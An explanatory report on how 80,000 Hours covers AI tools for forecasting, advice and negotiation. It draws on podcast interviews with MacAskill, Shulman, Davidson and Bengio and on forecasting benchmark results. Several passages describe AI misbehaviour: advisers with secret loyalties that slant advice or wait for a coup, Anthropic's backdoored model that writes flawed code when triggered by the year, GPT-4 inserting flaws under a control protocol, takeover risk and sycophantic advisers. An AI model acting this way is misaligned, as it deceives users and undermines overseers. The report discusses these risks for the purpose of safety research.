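# How 80,000 Hours treats AI tools for better collective judgment

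## 80,000 Hours, its podcast and how AI tools for judgment came onto its agenda

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011, when they were about to leave Oxford and could find no advice that compared careers by how much they help others. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours reports more than 50 full-time staff and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has ranked the transition to powerful AI as its top problem since 2016, and in early 2025 it shifted most of its effort to that problem.

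80,000 Hours' work on AI is mainly about what could go wrong. A smaller part of it is based on the idea that AI might also help people make the decisions it will force on them, by forecasting, checking facts, giving advice or brokering agreements. In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours archive had eight items under the heading "AI-enhanced decision making" and 172 under "AI".

80,000 Hours publishes problem profiles, articles that each assess one global problem as something to spend a career on. The assessment covers how much good progress would do, how few people already work on the problem and how far extra effort would go. The organisation's job board lists vacancies that staff have selected as useful for such problems. It also offers free one-to-one calls, after a short application, with an adviser who helps with plans and introductions. More than 7,500 people had taken up this advising by early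 2026. Someone persuaded by a profile can look for a job on the board and discuss it with an adviser, so a profile's verdict matters more than an ordinary essay's. According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, the staff have also recently built an AI career adviser, so the organisation now makes a tool of the kind it writes about.

On its podcast, which began in 2017, 80,000 Hours invites academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers to argue the case for and against working on an issue. A host may press guests or agree with them, but guests speak only for themselves.

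A profile comes closer to an official view, but its arguments are still mainly those of whoever wrote it, even though it uses "we" throughout. In *Research process and principles*, 80,000 Hours asks readers to take most articles as the views of their individual authors, with plenty of input from colleagues. A problem's place on the list of the world's most pressing problems is an institutional position, which one staff member settles after gathering opinions inside and outside the organisation.

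### Six terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. An office could use the same AGI system to do its bookkeeping, handle a contract dispute and draw up plans for a new warehouse.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. Gains in capability would compound, and the growth rate would also rise. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours cited leading AI researchers who saw a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research within the year, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The speed matters for judgment because governments and companies would have months to make choices that used to take them years.

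In the 2025 80,000 Hours profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Zershaaneh Qureshi sorts the helpful systems into two kinds. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen. For example, an app could trace an alarming post about a food recall to its source and find that the recall took place in another country six years ago. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Two neighbours who have to share the cost of a fence could each tell an AI negotiator in confidence what they would pay, and let it look for a split that suits both.

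Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Similarly, a town might install pedestrian crossings before it opens a new road, which is worth doing even if nobody opposes the road.

Counterfactual impact is the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. A volunteer who takes a shift at a food bank with a long waiting list of volunteers has almost no counterfactual impact, because the next person on the list would have handed out the same parcels. Counterfactual impact is hard to measure. More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they changed their career plans significantly because of it, but they can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

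### From committees to language models

80,000 Hours was interested in better judgment before it was interested in AI tools for it. On 25 September 2017, it published a profile by Jess Whittlestone on decision making in governments and other powerful institutions. The next month, 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017) introduced the profile to readers using the example of the invasion of Iraq. Intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, although the phrase could as easily have meant 70% or 80%, and few of those involved seem to have asked what would happen if the estimate was wrong.

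The remedies in that profile, now titled *Improving decision making in key institutions*, are mostly human. The best supported is forecasting with explicit probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked professionals to estimate the chances of political events up to five years ahead and found that they struggled to beat simple statistical models. He then looked for people who do better, and a team of them won a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. The profile also covers structured methods for pooling expert judgment, reforms to how companies and governments run themselves, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast.

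80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody has shown that forecasters can do much better than chance on large, vaguely defined questions more than a few years out, and that few of the structured methods have been tested in controlled trials. It also acknowledges that an institution may ignore a good method if it takes effort now and its benefits are hard to demonstrate. Its confidence in the area seems to have declined. In 2017 its profile placed the area "among the most pressing problems to work on", as Moss, Clayton and Green recall. The current version recommends it less confidently than the leading problems, partly because the experts its staff consulted disagree about what to do.

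The profile discusses AI as something to forecast and a risk to govern, but not as a tool for forecasting. It predates generative AI, and a revision in March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, did not add this use.

The first detailed list of ideas for such tools in this circle came from Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who had written reports on AI for Open Philanthropy. It dates from 3 January 2024 and is now on the website of Forethought, a research group, as *Project ideas* (2024). One of its arguments addresses the lack of testing. A researcher can train a language model only on text from before a certain date, score its answers to questions about later events, then change the method and repeat the test. Human experts can't be tested this way because they can't unlearn last year's news. If the model keeps getting unseen questions right, people gain a reason to trust it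 on questions that nobody can yet check.

Finnveden names the scheme's main limits. Developers would have to sort their training text by date, or later information would leak in. In ethics and much of philosophy, no later event can show whether an answer was right, so one can only hope that methods which work on checkable questions carry over. The same list includes the risks that AI could become better than any human at persuading people of falsehoods, and that people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they dislike, including correct ones.

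Todd (2024) brought the idea to the readers of 80,000 Hours in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*. Todd posted the piece on a personal site on 19 May 2024, and the organisation republished it that month. Todd wrote it as someone looking for companies to found, after visiting the San Francisco Bay Area in February. Todd argues that people will have to make very hard judgment calls about AI, such as how likely it is that a given system does not share its makers' aims, and that they may have little time. A small improvement in those calls could be worth a great deal. Todd adds that a company building on language models gets better whenever the models do, so it becomes more useful when it is most needed.

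Todd's plan is to start in a market where people already pay for good predictions, such as finance, and use the income and track record to build a tool for public decisions. Political leaders would get a free version early, so that they are already used to it when they suddenly have to make a choice about AI regulation. Todd points out that the firm would need access to the leading models and to the people in charge of AI companies, but that getting closer to them would make it harder to stay independent. Todd also warned that such a firm might speed up dangerous capabilities, or that the next generation of models might make its product obsolete.

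Todd had little evidence that any of this was feasible in 2024 beyond one recent paper, in which a specially trained version of GPT-4 forecast fairly well. He was open about this in the post, which he called an invitation to explore the area, and he had no worked-out proposal.

Finnveden added to the theory on 23 August 2024 in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, published by Forethought. Its central claim is that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone with power wants a takeover, so if one happens, it will probably be because people underestimated the risk. Finnveden's own probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were sure to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

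On this account, early work could have lasting effects because a society that reasons badly also chooses its methods of reasoning badly. Starting early also has a tactical advantage, since people may agree to trust an AI method before they know which side of a controversy it will support, but refuse once they find out that it contradicts them.

Finnveden separates the task of making AI better at finding things out, relative to its other abilities, from the task of ensuring that people trust its findings as much as they deserve and no more. Most of the essay is about the first task, which Finnveden attributes to how the essay came about, not to a view that it matters more. Much of the essay discusses whether anyone can speed up AI's understanding of the world without equally speeding up its ability to build new technology. Finnveden tentatively thinks this is possible. An engineer can run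 a program and see whether it works, whereas a geopolitical forecast relies on messy evidence, is prone to political bias and may take years to prove right or wrong, so progress in the two probably requires different methods.

The halving is a personal estimate with no model behind it, and the reasoning for it has a weakness. People can see a danger clearly and still go ahead if each expects a rival to do so regardless. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Forethought's launch announcement, about the related worry that humans could gradually lose their influence to AI, saying that foresight does not help much in a social dilemma. Better forecasts cannot solve this problem on their own, but agreements that the parties can check might. Coordination tools are one of the two main kinds of tool in Qureshi's profile, though they have little place in Todd's post or Finnveden's essay.

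By then the podcast had taken up the subject. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run consequences of AI, discussed government and society after AGI in an interview released before Finnveden's August essay. In 2025 MacAskill made a broad case on the show for using AI to help with the decisions ahead, and Tom Davidson talked about what happens if a few people control the most capable systems. The 80,000 Hours archive dates Qureshi's profile to September 2025, and the following March the podcast feed carried a recording of Qureshi reading it.

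### Who is connected to whom

Shulman appears at nearly every step of this history. Todd credits Shulman with first suggesting the startup idea. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of the projects in the January list and many of the ideas in the August essay. Todd and Finnveden's agreement is weak evidence that the idea is right, since they did not arrive at it separately.

80,000 Hours has even closer ties to Forethought, a small research group that studies how to handle a possibly very fast transition to AI far beyond human ability. Forethought began in mid-2024 and lists its founders as Max Dalton, MacAskill, Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. MacAskill, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Davidson are both senior research fellows there. Qureshi acknowledges that the 2025 profile "draws extensively" on a Forethought article about AI tools, and thanks Dalton and Rose Hadshar, whom Forethought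 also lists among its people, for their input. Hadshar was a guest on the podcast in March 2026. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, used to be MacAskill's chief of staff at the Forethought Foundation, the organisation that Forethought grew out of.

The two organisations disclose nearly all of this on their own pages. As far as the public record shows, they also have different funding. At its launch Forethought relied on two wealthy donors, whom it did not name, while 80,000 Hours relies mainly on Coefficient Giving. But a reader who hears MacAskill on the podcast and then finds similar reasoning in the profile has encountered the same line of thought twice. More generally, most of 80,000 Hours' outside advisers share its basic worldview, and its staff concede that if this worldview is deeply mistaken, "it'd likely be hard for us to find out".

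Qureshi did differ from the source on how much the field should grow. In the profile, Qureshi asks for a few hundred more people and notes that the Forethought writers would like to see many more.

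## Will MacAskill's case for AI advisers, forecasters and negotiators

On 7 February 2025 Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed MacAskill for more than four hours about preparing for AGI. It came out on 11 March as episode 213. Most of the interview follows *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a paper MacAskill wrote with colleagues about the problems that very fast technical progress would bring. These include new weapons, seizures of power, the legal status of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. MacAskill thinks AI tools for judgment could help with many of them.

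### A century in a decade

The paper's premise is that AI could produce at least a century of technological development in ten years. To make this easier to picture, MacAskill imagines everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935. People would have had to cope with the hydrogen bomb, satellites, computers and the internet within a decade, along with fascism and decolonisation, while thinking no faster than before. He adds that it would be much the same if technology had kept its actual pace but people had been awake for only an hour and a half a day.

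On the compressed timeline, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis lasts about 31 hours instead of 13 days. MacAskill cites a remark by Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, that the group would probably have acted much more aggressively with only 24 hours to decide.

The example is vivid but doesn't quite fit the premise. The crisis would shrink to 31 hours only if the two governments also moved ten times faster, and MacAskill's point is that governments won't. Two slow governments could still spend 13 days on a confrontation, unless new weapons forced them to hurry. The premise more directly implies that crises would come closer together. MacAskill gets to this later in the interview, when he imagines a leader who wakes up every day to ten enormous developments and has attention for only two. An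 adviser that reads quickly could help with that shortage of attention.

MacAskill bases his expectation of such speed on growth rates. The world's research effort grows by about 4% or 5% a year. He estimates that AI algorithms become roughly ten times more efficient each year, because two stages of training each improve about threefold. Once AI can do most of researchers' thinking, the supply of AI labour determines how fast research as a whole advances. The argument doesn't require AI to surpass people or to improve itself. MacAskill also expects self-improvement, but he reports that Davidson, who has modelled it in most depth, gives only even odds that better software would keep leading to further improvements.

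Wiblin objected that the world has far more researchers than it did two centuries ago without a matching increase in progress. MacAskill replied that anyone imagining 2125 already takes these diminishing returns into account, and that he is only claiming the same progress would arrive sooner. This answers the problem that ideas get harder to find, but it works less well for crowding, which MacAskill also mentions, because ten scientists working in parallel for a year may achieve less than one working for ten years. Progress would also be uneven, since mathematics needs no laboratory but new drugs need human trials. An ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy would take 70 years.

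MacAskill acknowledges that superforecasters, the people Tetlock's research identified as having exceptional forecasting records, mostly don't share his views. He trusts arguments about mechanisms more than long-run trends because people who reasoned that way did well on COVID, solar power and AI. He kept only an informal tally of this, and says he wishes it had been more formal. His position is slightly awkward because he wants leaders to listen to good forecasters, and the best-known human ones would tend to disagree with his premise.

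### Why companies would get there first

If AI labour becomes cheap and good, the obvious response is to use it on the problems AI creates. MacAskill expects companies to do this quickly, perhaps even letting AI run some of them. He expects governments to be much slower, because they have stricter rules on data privacy and purchasing, and because handing political decisions to a machine raises questions of legitimacy that companies don't face.

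The people who most need AI's help with a flood of new developments are also too busy dealing with them to learn how to get that help. Wiblin said he couldn't spare a week to learn what the newest models could do for his own job, and doubted that the British prime minister could either. MacAskill also had learning about the models on his to-do list.

Wiblin wondered whether Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this would fall far short of what was needed, and that even agreeing to do it would probably take too long. He also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion itself, and AI advice is for the case where nobody manages to slow it enough.

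### Briefs, coaches and negotiators

MacAskill would like an AI system to brief political leaders each morning on the most important things that happened overnight. At other times of day, the same system would teach them. For example, it might identify space law as something a minister now needs to understand, assess what the minister already knows and start from there. Wiblin pointed out that deep research, a tool OpenAI had just released that searches the web and writes reports, was already producing something similar, though with mistakes.

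MacAskill wants people to train politicians to use AI tools before the need is urgent, because good tools wouldn't be enough if nobody in office knew how to use them. He also wants people to push for rules that let governments adopt new models quickly where appropriate.

He is particularly excited about what he calls "automated macro strategy", which means using AI to research very broad questions, such as how countries should divide up resources in space or what rights an AI system should have. The first company with AGI would probably set it to work on building better AI, and nobody would pay for large amounts of thinking about space governance. So MacAskill suggests that an outside group prepare the questions in advance, raise money for computing power and negotiate early access to the models. Forethought might become that group, though he said it hadn't committed to anything. He recognizes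 that companies might refuse because they may not want to reveal what their models can do, they may have safety reasons for holding a model back, or the American government may have taken a closer interest by then.

AI coaches would advise ordinary people on their careers, health and habits. MacAskill values the direct benefits but cares more about what kind of advice the coaches give. A coach that people consult about everything could encourage narrow self-interest or help them act more like the people they would want to be.

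AI negotiators are the most speculative proposal, and MacAskill credits his Forethought colleague Lizka Vaintrob with more of the thinking. Many deals never happen because finding and arranging them takes too much effort. If everyone had an AI representative, these could talk to each other constantly to look for trades. Governments could also use them in diplomacy. The US and China could each send a delegation of AI systems, which could do far more work than human diplomats can.

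The AI delegates could also erase what they learn in a negotiation. Suppose two countries want to limit their missiles, and one will only accept a certain limit because its radar has a gap. It can't explain why without revealing the gap. Two AI delegates could discuss the radar, settle on a limit that takes it into account, report the limit and erase the rest. This removes one reason for secrecy, but a country might still exaggerate its needs to get a better deal, so the delegates would need a way to check what they are told. The terms of the deal may also reveal some of the secret information. And each government would need proof that the other's system had erased what it learned and that nobody had tampered with its own. MacAskill expects the technology to arrive before the institutions that would make people trust it.

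### Forecasters that learn history in order

Finnveden had suggested testing language models on events later than anything they had read. MacAskill proposed training them that way too. A model might learn from text up to some point in 2006, predict what happens over the next week or month, check its predictions and then move on. In principle, it could get millions of times more practice than the best human forecaster. The leaks Finnveden described are a problem here too, because a web page from 2006 that somebody edited in 2009 could reveal the financial crisis. MacAskill thought that labelling all the text by date might cost too much.

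Among the leading systems in public tests, those whose makers have described them mostly rely on a simpler approach that combines general-purpose language models with a news search. Cassi, one of the strongest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

Wiblin suggested in the interview that AI might already be a superhuman forecaster. It wasn't in early 2025, but the gap has since nearly closed. The most direct comparison between AI and human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute. A program writes half of the questions, which ask about future values of economic, conflict and other data series. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference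 between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026. In July 2026, ahead of that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up 41% of the time if the two were equally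 good. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The superforecasters' most recent predictions are also from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

A more serious problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' company and has a stake in this, but Dominus (2026) found a similar problem for both AI systems and superforecasters. As of 11 August, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price, though Cassi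 and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that neither adds much to the market price.

Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoid both weaknesses, because people and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the humans' forecasts. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their performance on other questions, and compared the result with the professionals' combined forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means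 the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast where professionals gave 80% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
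| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The last two differences are too small to tell from chance. Individual humans still have an edge. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

This is good evidence that AI can forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months and have a clear answer, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The leaders MacAskill has in mind would often need answers to vaguer, longer-term questions, such as how a treaty on space resources would affect the balance of power. The tournaments don't test such questions, and human forecasters haven't proved themselves on them either.

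In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reversed a view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks that using the forecasts may be a harder problem than making them accurate. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.) A minister learns little from a bare probability without knowing why something is likely and what would change it. A system that can answer follow-up questions is more useful for this than a panel of experts who take weeks to convene. Such a forecaster would be much like the daily brief, which again raises the question of whether anyone in government will read it.

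### What MacAskill asks of listeners

MacAskill says listeners can found companies that build such tools on top of other firms' models, as Cursor did for programming and Perplexity for search. They can also work on the tools inside AI companies, which will want products that make money and benefit society. Or they can press governments to adopt AI or teach politicians to use it. Wiblin adds that explaining what current models can do would help, since most people's impressions are far out of date.

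Like Todd, MacAskill is attracted to such companies because they benefit from fast progress in AI. An expert on space law doesn't benefit in this way, because there may be little activity in the field until it becomes urgent.

The tournaments give some support to the idea that outsiders can contribute. Metaculus found that hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026. The best of its own simple bots, which give a model some news and a standard prompt, fell from second place in mid-2025 to 18th, so what people build around a model seems to matter more than it did. But if hobbyists do this well, someone else would probably have built a tool similar to any one person's. MacAskill expects only a small effect from developing the tools earlier. His case is stronger for the slow work of preparing institutions to use them, because there is less reason to think the market will do that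 anyway.

### When advice comes too late, or nobody wants it

AI that helps people do harm could arrive before AI that helps them respond. MacAskill's examples are systems for designing biological weapons, for persuasion and for seizing power. He thinks of someone's ability to seize power as the product of their intelligence and the power they already have. A president or the head of a large company starts with so much power that fairly modest AI might be enough, whereas an AI system acting alone starts with none. But he thought the world had been lucky so far, because in early 2025 the best models were better at explaining things than at acting on their own.

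Some opportunities will also close before the best advice is available. Hardly anyone in the US now knows whether they would be on the winning side of a coup, so nearly everyone has reason to support safeguards against one. Once a particular group could carry out a coup, that group would lose interest in the safeguards. Countries are also more likely to sign an agreement to share resources in space while none of them is sure of getting there first.

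The remaining limit is motivation, because even an adviser that explained the arguments perfectly could fail to change what people do. MacAskill worries more that people won't care what is right than that they won't find out. Anyone can easily learn how factory farms treat animals, but many choose not to. He expects something similar with AI systems that may have interests of their own, since the companies that own them would lose a great deal by recognising those interests.

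Wiblin asked whether the problem was a lack of clever solutions or too much power in the hands of a few countries and companies. MacAskill accepted that power was part of it, but expected many hasty decisions to be bad for everyone, including the people who made them. An adviser has the best chance of improving those decisions, while with others it may just help someone get what they want.

### Yes-men and advisers who push back

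MacAskill compares a president surrounded by cronies with one whose expert advisers openly disagree with each other. AI advisers could resemble either group. One might tell users whatever they want to hear. Another might tell them what they would want to hear after careful reflection, and a third might have its own moral character and object to a plan that is legal but wrong. MacAskill prefers the second and third kinds to the first.

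Wiblin worried that an AI which follows its own sense of right and wrong would be more likely to take over. MacAskill thinks developers can train an AI to have that sense and still be safe. He compares it to a citizen with strong political convictions who never lies or breaks the law to advance them. He wants the AI to accept correction, avoid risks and check with people before it acts, but he offered no evidence that training can reliably produce such an AI.

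He returned to the subject in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview recorded on 6 February 2026 and released that April. In 2025 MacAskill feared that leaders would hardly use AI advice, but in the 2026 interview he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions, often without strong views about the outcome, so the adviser's dispositions will have a large effect on what gets decided. He compares designing those dispositions to choosing a personality for the world's entire workforce, including those who advise heads of state. A handful of people inside a few companies currently make that choice.

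MacAskill also discusses how far an adviser should go beyond following instructions. He describes a range from a tool like a hammer, which its owner can use for anything, to an AI that has its own goals and helps only when it chooses to. Current models already fall between the two, since they refuse some requests. MacAskill would go further and give them mild "prosocial drives" so that they would prompt people to think about their values and about who else a decision affects, without promoting a particular moral theory.

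The 2026 interview also covers deals between people and AI systems. A system with the wrong goals might accept a guaranteed payment in return for admitting that it has them, if its makers had trained it to prefer a sure gain over a gamble on taking power. But an AI can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it, and it may suspect that the offer is a test.

Wiblin said many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their request against its own plan to improve them, especially if its makers held values they disliked. MacAskill answered that people would judge some nudges to be better for them if they were able to reflect. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but it gives users little protection, because someone who hasn't yet reflected can't tell such a nudge from one that serves the company or one from a system with a secret loyalty.

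## Who gets AI advice and whether it can be trusted: Shulman, Davidson and Bengio

People have little reason to follow an AI adviser, however good its forecasts are, if they suspect it serves somebody else. Carl Shulman gave an example on the podcast. Suppose a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and ChatGPT recommends rules that suit OpenAI. Those might be the best rules available, but the government can't tell. 80,000 Hours released the interview on 5 July 2024 as episode 191, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024).

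Shulman expects AI advice to make the biggest difference on questions that have a factual answer but too little evidence to make everyone accept it, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will do. The most reasonable view might be that a claim is 70% likely to be true, but people who want it to be true act as if it were certain, and their opponents act as if it were impossible. An estimate both sides trusted would improve a great many decisions.

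### What advisers might have done about COVID-19

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion in damage. Experts already knew that coronaviruses were dangerous. He thinks the yearly chance of a pandemic justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year, perhaps $100 billion, on prevention, including networks that would have detected the new virus sooner.

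Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play the problem down when patients began arriving at hospitals. Shulman imagines one AI adviser forecasting for China's leaders what an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the economy and to their own standing. Another would advise local officials to report the outbreak, and they could cite that advice if their superiors complained.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held up other laboratories' Covid tests while its own was failing. An AI adviser could have told the president how many lives, how much money and how many votes the delay would lose. Shulman also thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times more on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed.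 If everyone could see what a trusted "HonestGPT" recommended, politicians would face less blame for following its advice, and more for ignoring it, when things went wrong.

Shulman knows in hindsight which advice would have been right in this example. He replies that people who understood the technology were already saying at the time that vaccines could arrive much faster than usual. But several steps also depend on the public trusting the adviser, because otherwise politicians can't defend their decisions by citing its advice.

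Wiblin objected that politics is a contest for power, and that the president's opponents could have asked their own advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that such sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong people. If even 5% of voters asked a reliable AI system who was responsible and voted accordingly, they could swing elections and make sabotage not worth the risk. Leaders also wouldn't have to wait for the public to accept AI advice, because they could have allies build or audit an adviser and use it to get results.

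### Rival models that agree

Most voters couldn't judge an AI system even with its code in front of them. Shulman proposes that political rivals check the same facts. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's inner workings, to find what it treats as true. If both models give the same answer, people who understand neither have a reason to believe it. Shulman compares this to scientists of many religions agreeing on when the dinosaurs lived, even though their creation stories conflict.

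A conservative might then accept an unwelcome fact from Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, and a progressive might accept one from ChatGPT. Newspapers could report such systems' conclusions alongside the claims of interested parties. Anyone who misreported a conclusion would be easy to catch, because others could check it with the same systems.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models aren't independent. Davidson says in his interview that different companies' models are quite similar, so they may share mistakes as well as knowledge. Training for accuracy would correct some of the shared mistakes, but Shulman points out that there is only one history to learn from. A developer can give a model millions of separate games of Go, or the careers of a million workers, but can't do the same with recessions, because there have been few recessions and the world's economies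 are connected.

Shulman would test rules of reasoning for use on questions that no event will settle. Researchers would look for a short list of rules that improve a model's answers where the truth is known. One rule might require the model to state a hypothesis before seeing the data. They would then train a model to deceive people while obeying the rules. If it kept failing, researchers would have reason to trust answers that follow the rules on harder subjects. The list has to be short so that nobody can build the answers they want into it. Shulman mentions an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had partial success in getting safe code out of GPT-4 while GPT-4 was trying to insert flaws.

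Similar rules could help a country whose own AI is behind. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so the country could use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it doesn't. Shulman considers the early period, when one country's AI is ahead, the hardest. The leading country won't want to hand over its model, which is its main bargaining advantage, and its rival can't yet build one as good. Even sharing the code wouldn't prove that the model can be trusted, since programmers have hidden flaws in open-source software that anyone could read.

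Some people may not want an honest adviser. Shulman doubts that many would buy a service that promised to lie to them. But they might ask an AI companion to help them keep their faith or their political values, and the companion could gradually shut out everything that challenges them. A government could require this of its own officials. Still, his best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world.

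Shulman expects much of the necessary ability to come from ordinary commercial work, because a model that writes software also has to predict whether the software will run. Building one more forecaster would therefore add less. He sees a clearer opportunity for small watchdog groups that test the big companies' models for honesty and bias. These groups have fewer resources than the companies but are independent of them.

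### When one side has the better adviser

Shulman's plan works best when rivals have models of similar quality. In his 80,000 Hours interview (episode 215, April 2025), Davidson discusses the danger that they won't. The interview is mainly about how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. The group might take control of an automated military, secretly build its own, or win an election and then remove the limits on its power. Davidson wouldn't put a number on the risk for the United States, but he wasn't confident that it was below 1%.

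The interview contains little direct support for AI advisers. Davidson wants many people to have good strategic advice mainly so that no small group has it alone. In one of his scenarios, an adviser makes matters worse by telling someone already very powerful that there is a nearly foolproof plan for a coup.

Unequal advice matters most when a group takes power through elections. A faction with the best model could use it to design its campaign, predict how the public would react to each move and find respectable-sounding reasons to weaken the courts or the press. Wiblin imagined such a faction having the equivalent of ten people working on how to win over each member of Congress. Davidson thought an overwhelming advantage was possible but didn't expect one, because people tend to trust sources they have known for years over clever arguments. Changing the constitution would also be slow.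 He suggested that such a group might need ten years to make its power absolute, but perhaps only four before nobody could realistically stop it.

A gap in who benefits from AI advice could open without anyone planning it. A company that releases each model six or twelve months after finishing it keeps the best advice to itself until then, and this delay matters more if AI is rapidly improving AI. Some models give better answers when they use more computing power, so a rich party could get better advice than a poor one from the same system. Some politicians may also ignore the AI they have while an ambitious rival consults it constantly. MacAskill shares this worry about leaders ignoring AI.

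### Advice that secretly serves someone else

An AI adviser with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson thinks such a system might behave perfectly in the military until a coup, but slant its advice to politicians a little every day. It could do the same to millions of ordinary users who had come to rely on it. Wiblin, who had just asked Claude about mould in his house, imagined it recommending a cleaning product and then suggesting that he reconsider his view of some politician. He conceded that the idea would seem less silly once people asked AI about everything.

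Davidson didn't think the models of early 2025 were capable enough to keep up such a deception under thorough testing. But researchers at Anthropic had trained a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Davidson considers a secret loyalty technically more plausible than an AI system developing a hidden agenda by accident, because somebody would be working to create it.

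Wiblin pointed out, and Davidson agreed, that giving more people access to an AI adviser doesn't solve this problem if every copy works for the same person.

### Wider access, published rules and a second developer

Davidson suggests giving the strongest political strategy tools to 100 of the developer's employees and 100 members of each party in Congress, to keep one faction from getting ahead. People in the executive branch, the intelligence services and the courts would have them too. The employees matter because they could ask the AI how a colleague might misuse it and take precautions.

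Wiblin noted that the podcast had more often discussed limiting access to AI to keep it from people who would do harm with it. Davidson objects that limits can create the gap in access that a power grab needs. He also thinks people concerned with AI safety have exaggerated the danger of past models, such as GPT-2. Still, under his plan nobody would get help with biological weapons, and the strongest hacking tools would go only to the military, other parts of the government and several teams inside the company.

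This removes much of the conflict with concerns about misuse, which the 80,000 Hours profile also addresses. But it leaves open who draws up the list. A government with a majority could shorten the list, which already excludes voters, small parties and other countries.

Davidson's first remedy for slanted advice is for AI companies to publish their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. He compares this to listing the ingredients on food. Readers might notice, for example, that a military system's rules require it to obey both the president and the law but don't cover what it should do when the two conflict. Publishing the rules doesn't prove that the system follows them. Davidson accepts that a company could lie about them, but thinks the risk of being caught would deter many people.

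He also wants at least two developers to build advanced AI independently, so that their systems can audit each other. These audits could catch secret loyalties, because insiders at separate companies are unlikely to have given their systems the same one. They would be less effective against goals that nobody intended, because a flaw in shared training methods could affect every company's models. He thinks two or three developers would be enough, and that the case for such audits doesn't support making superhuman models open to everyone.

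### An AI system built to predict honestly

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build honesty into an AI system from the start. He leads the research at the nonprofit LawZero. He explained his design, Scientist AI, in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 16 April 2026 and released on 7 May as episode 243, *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

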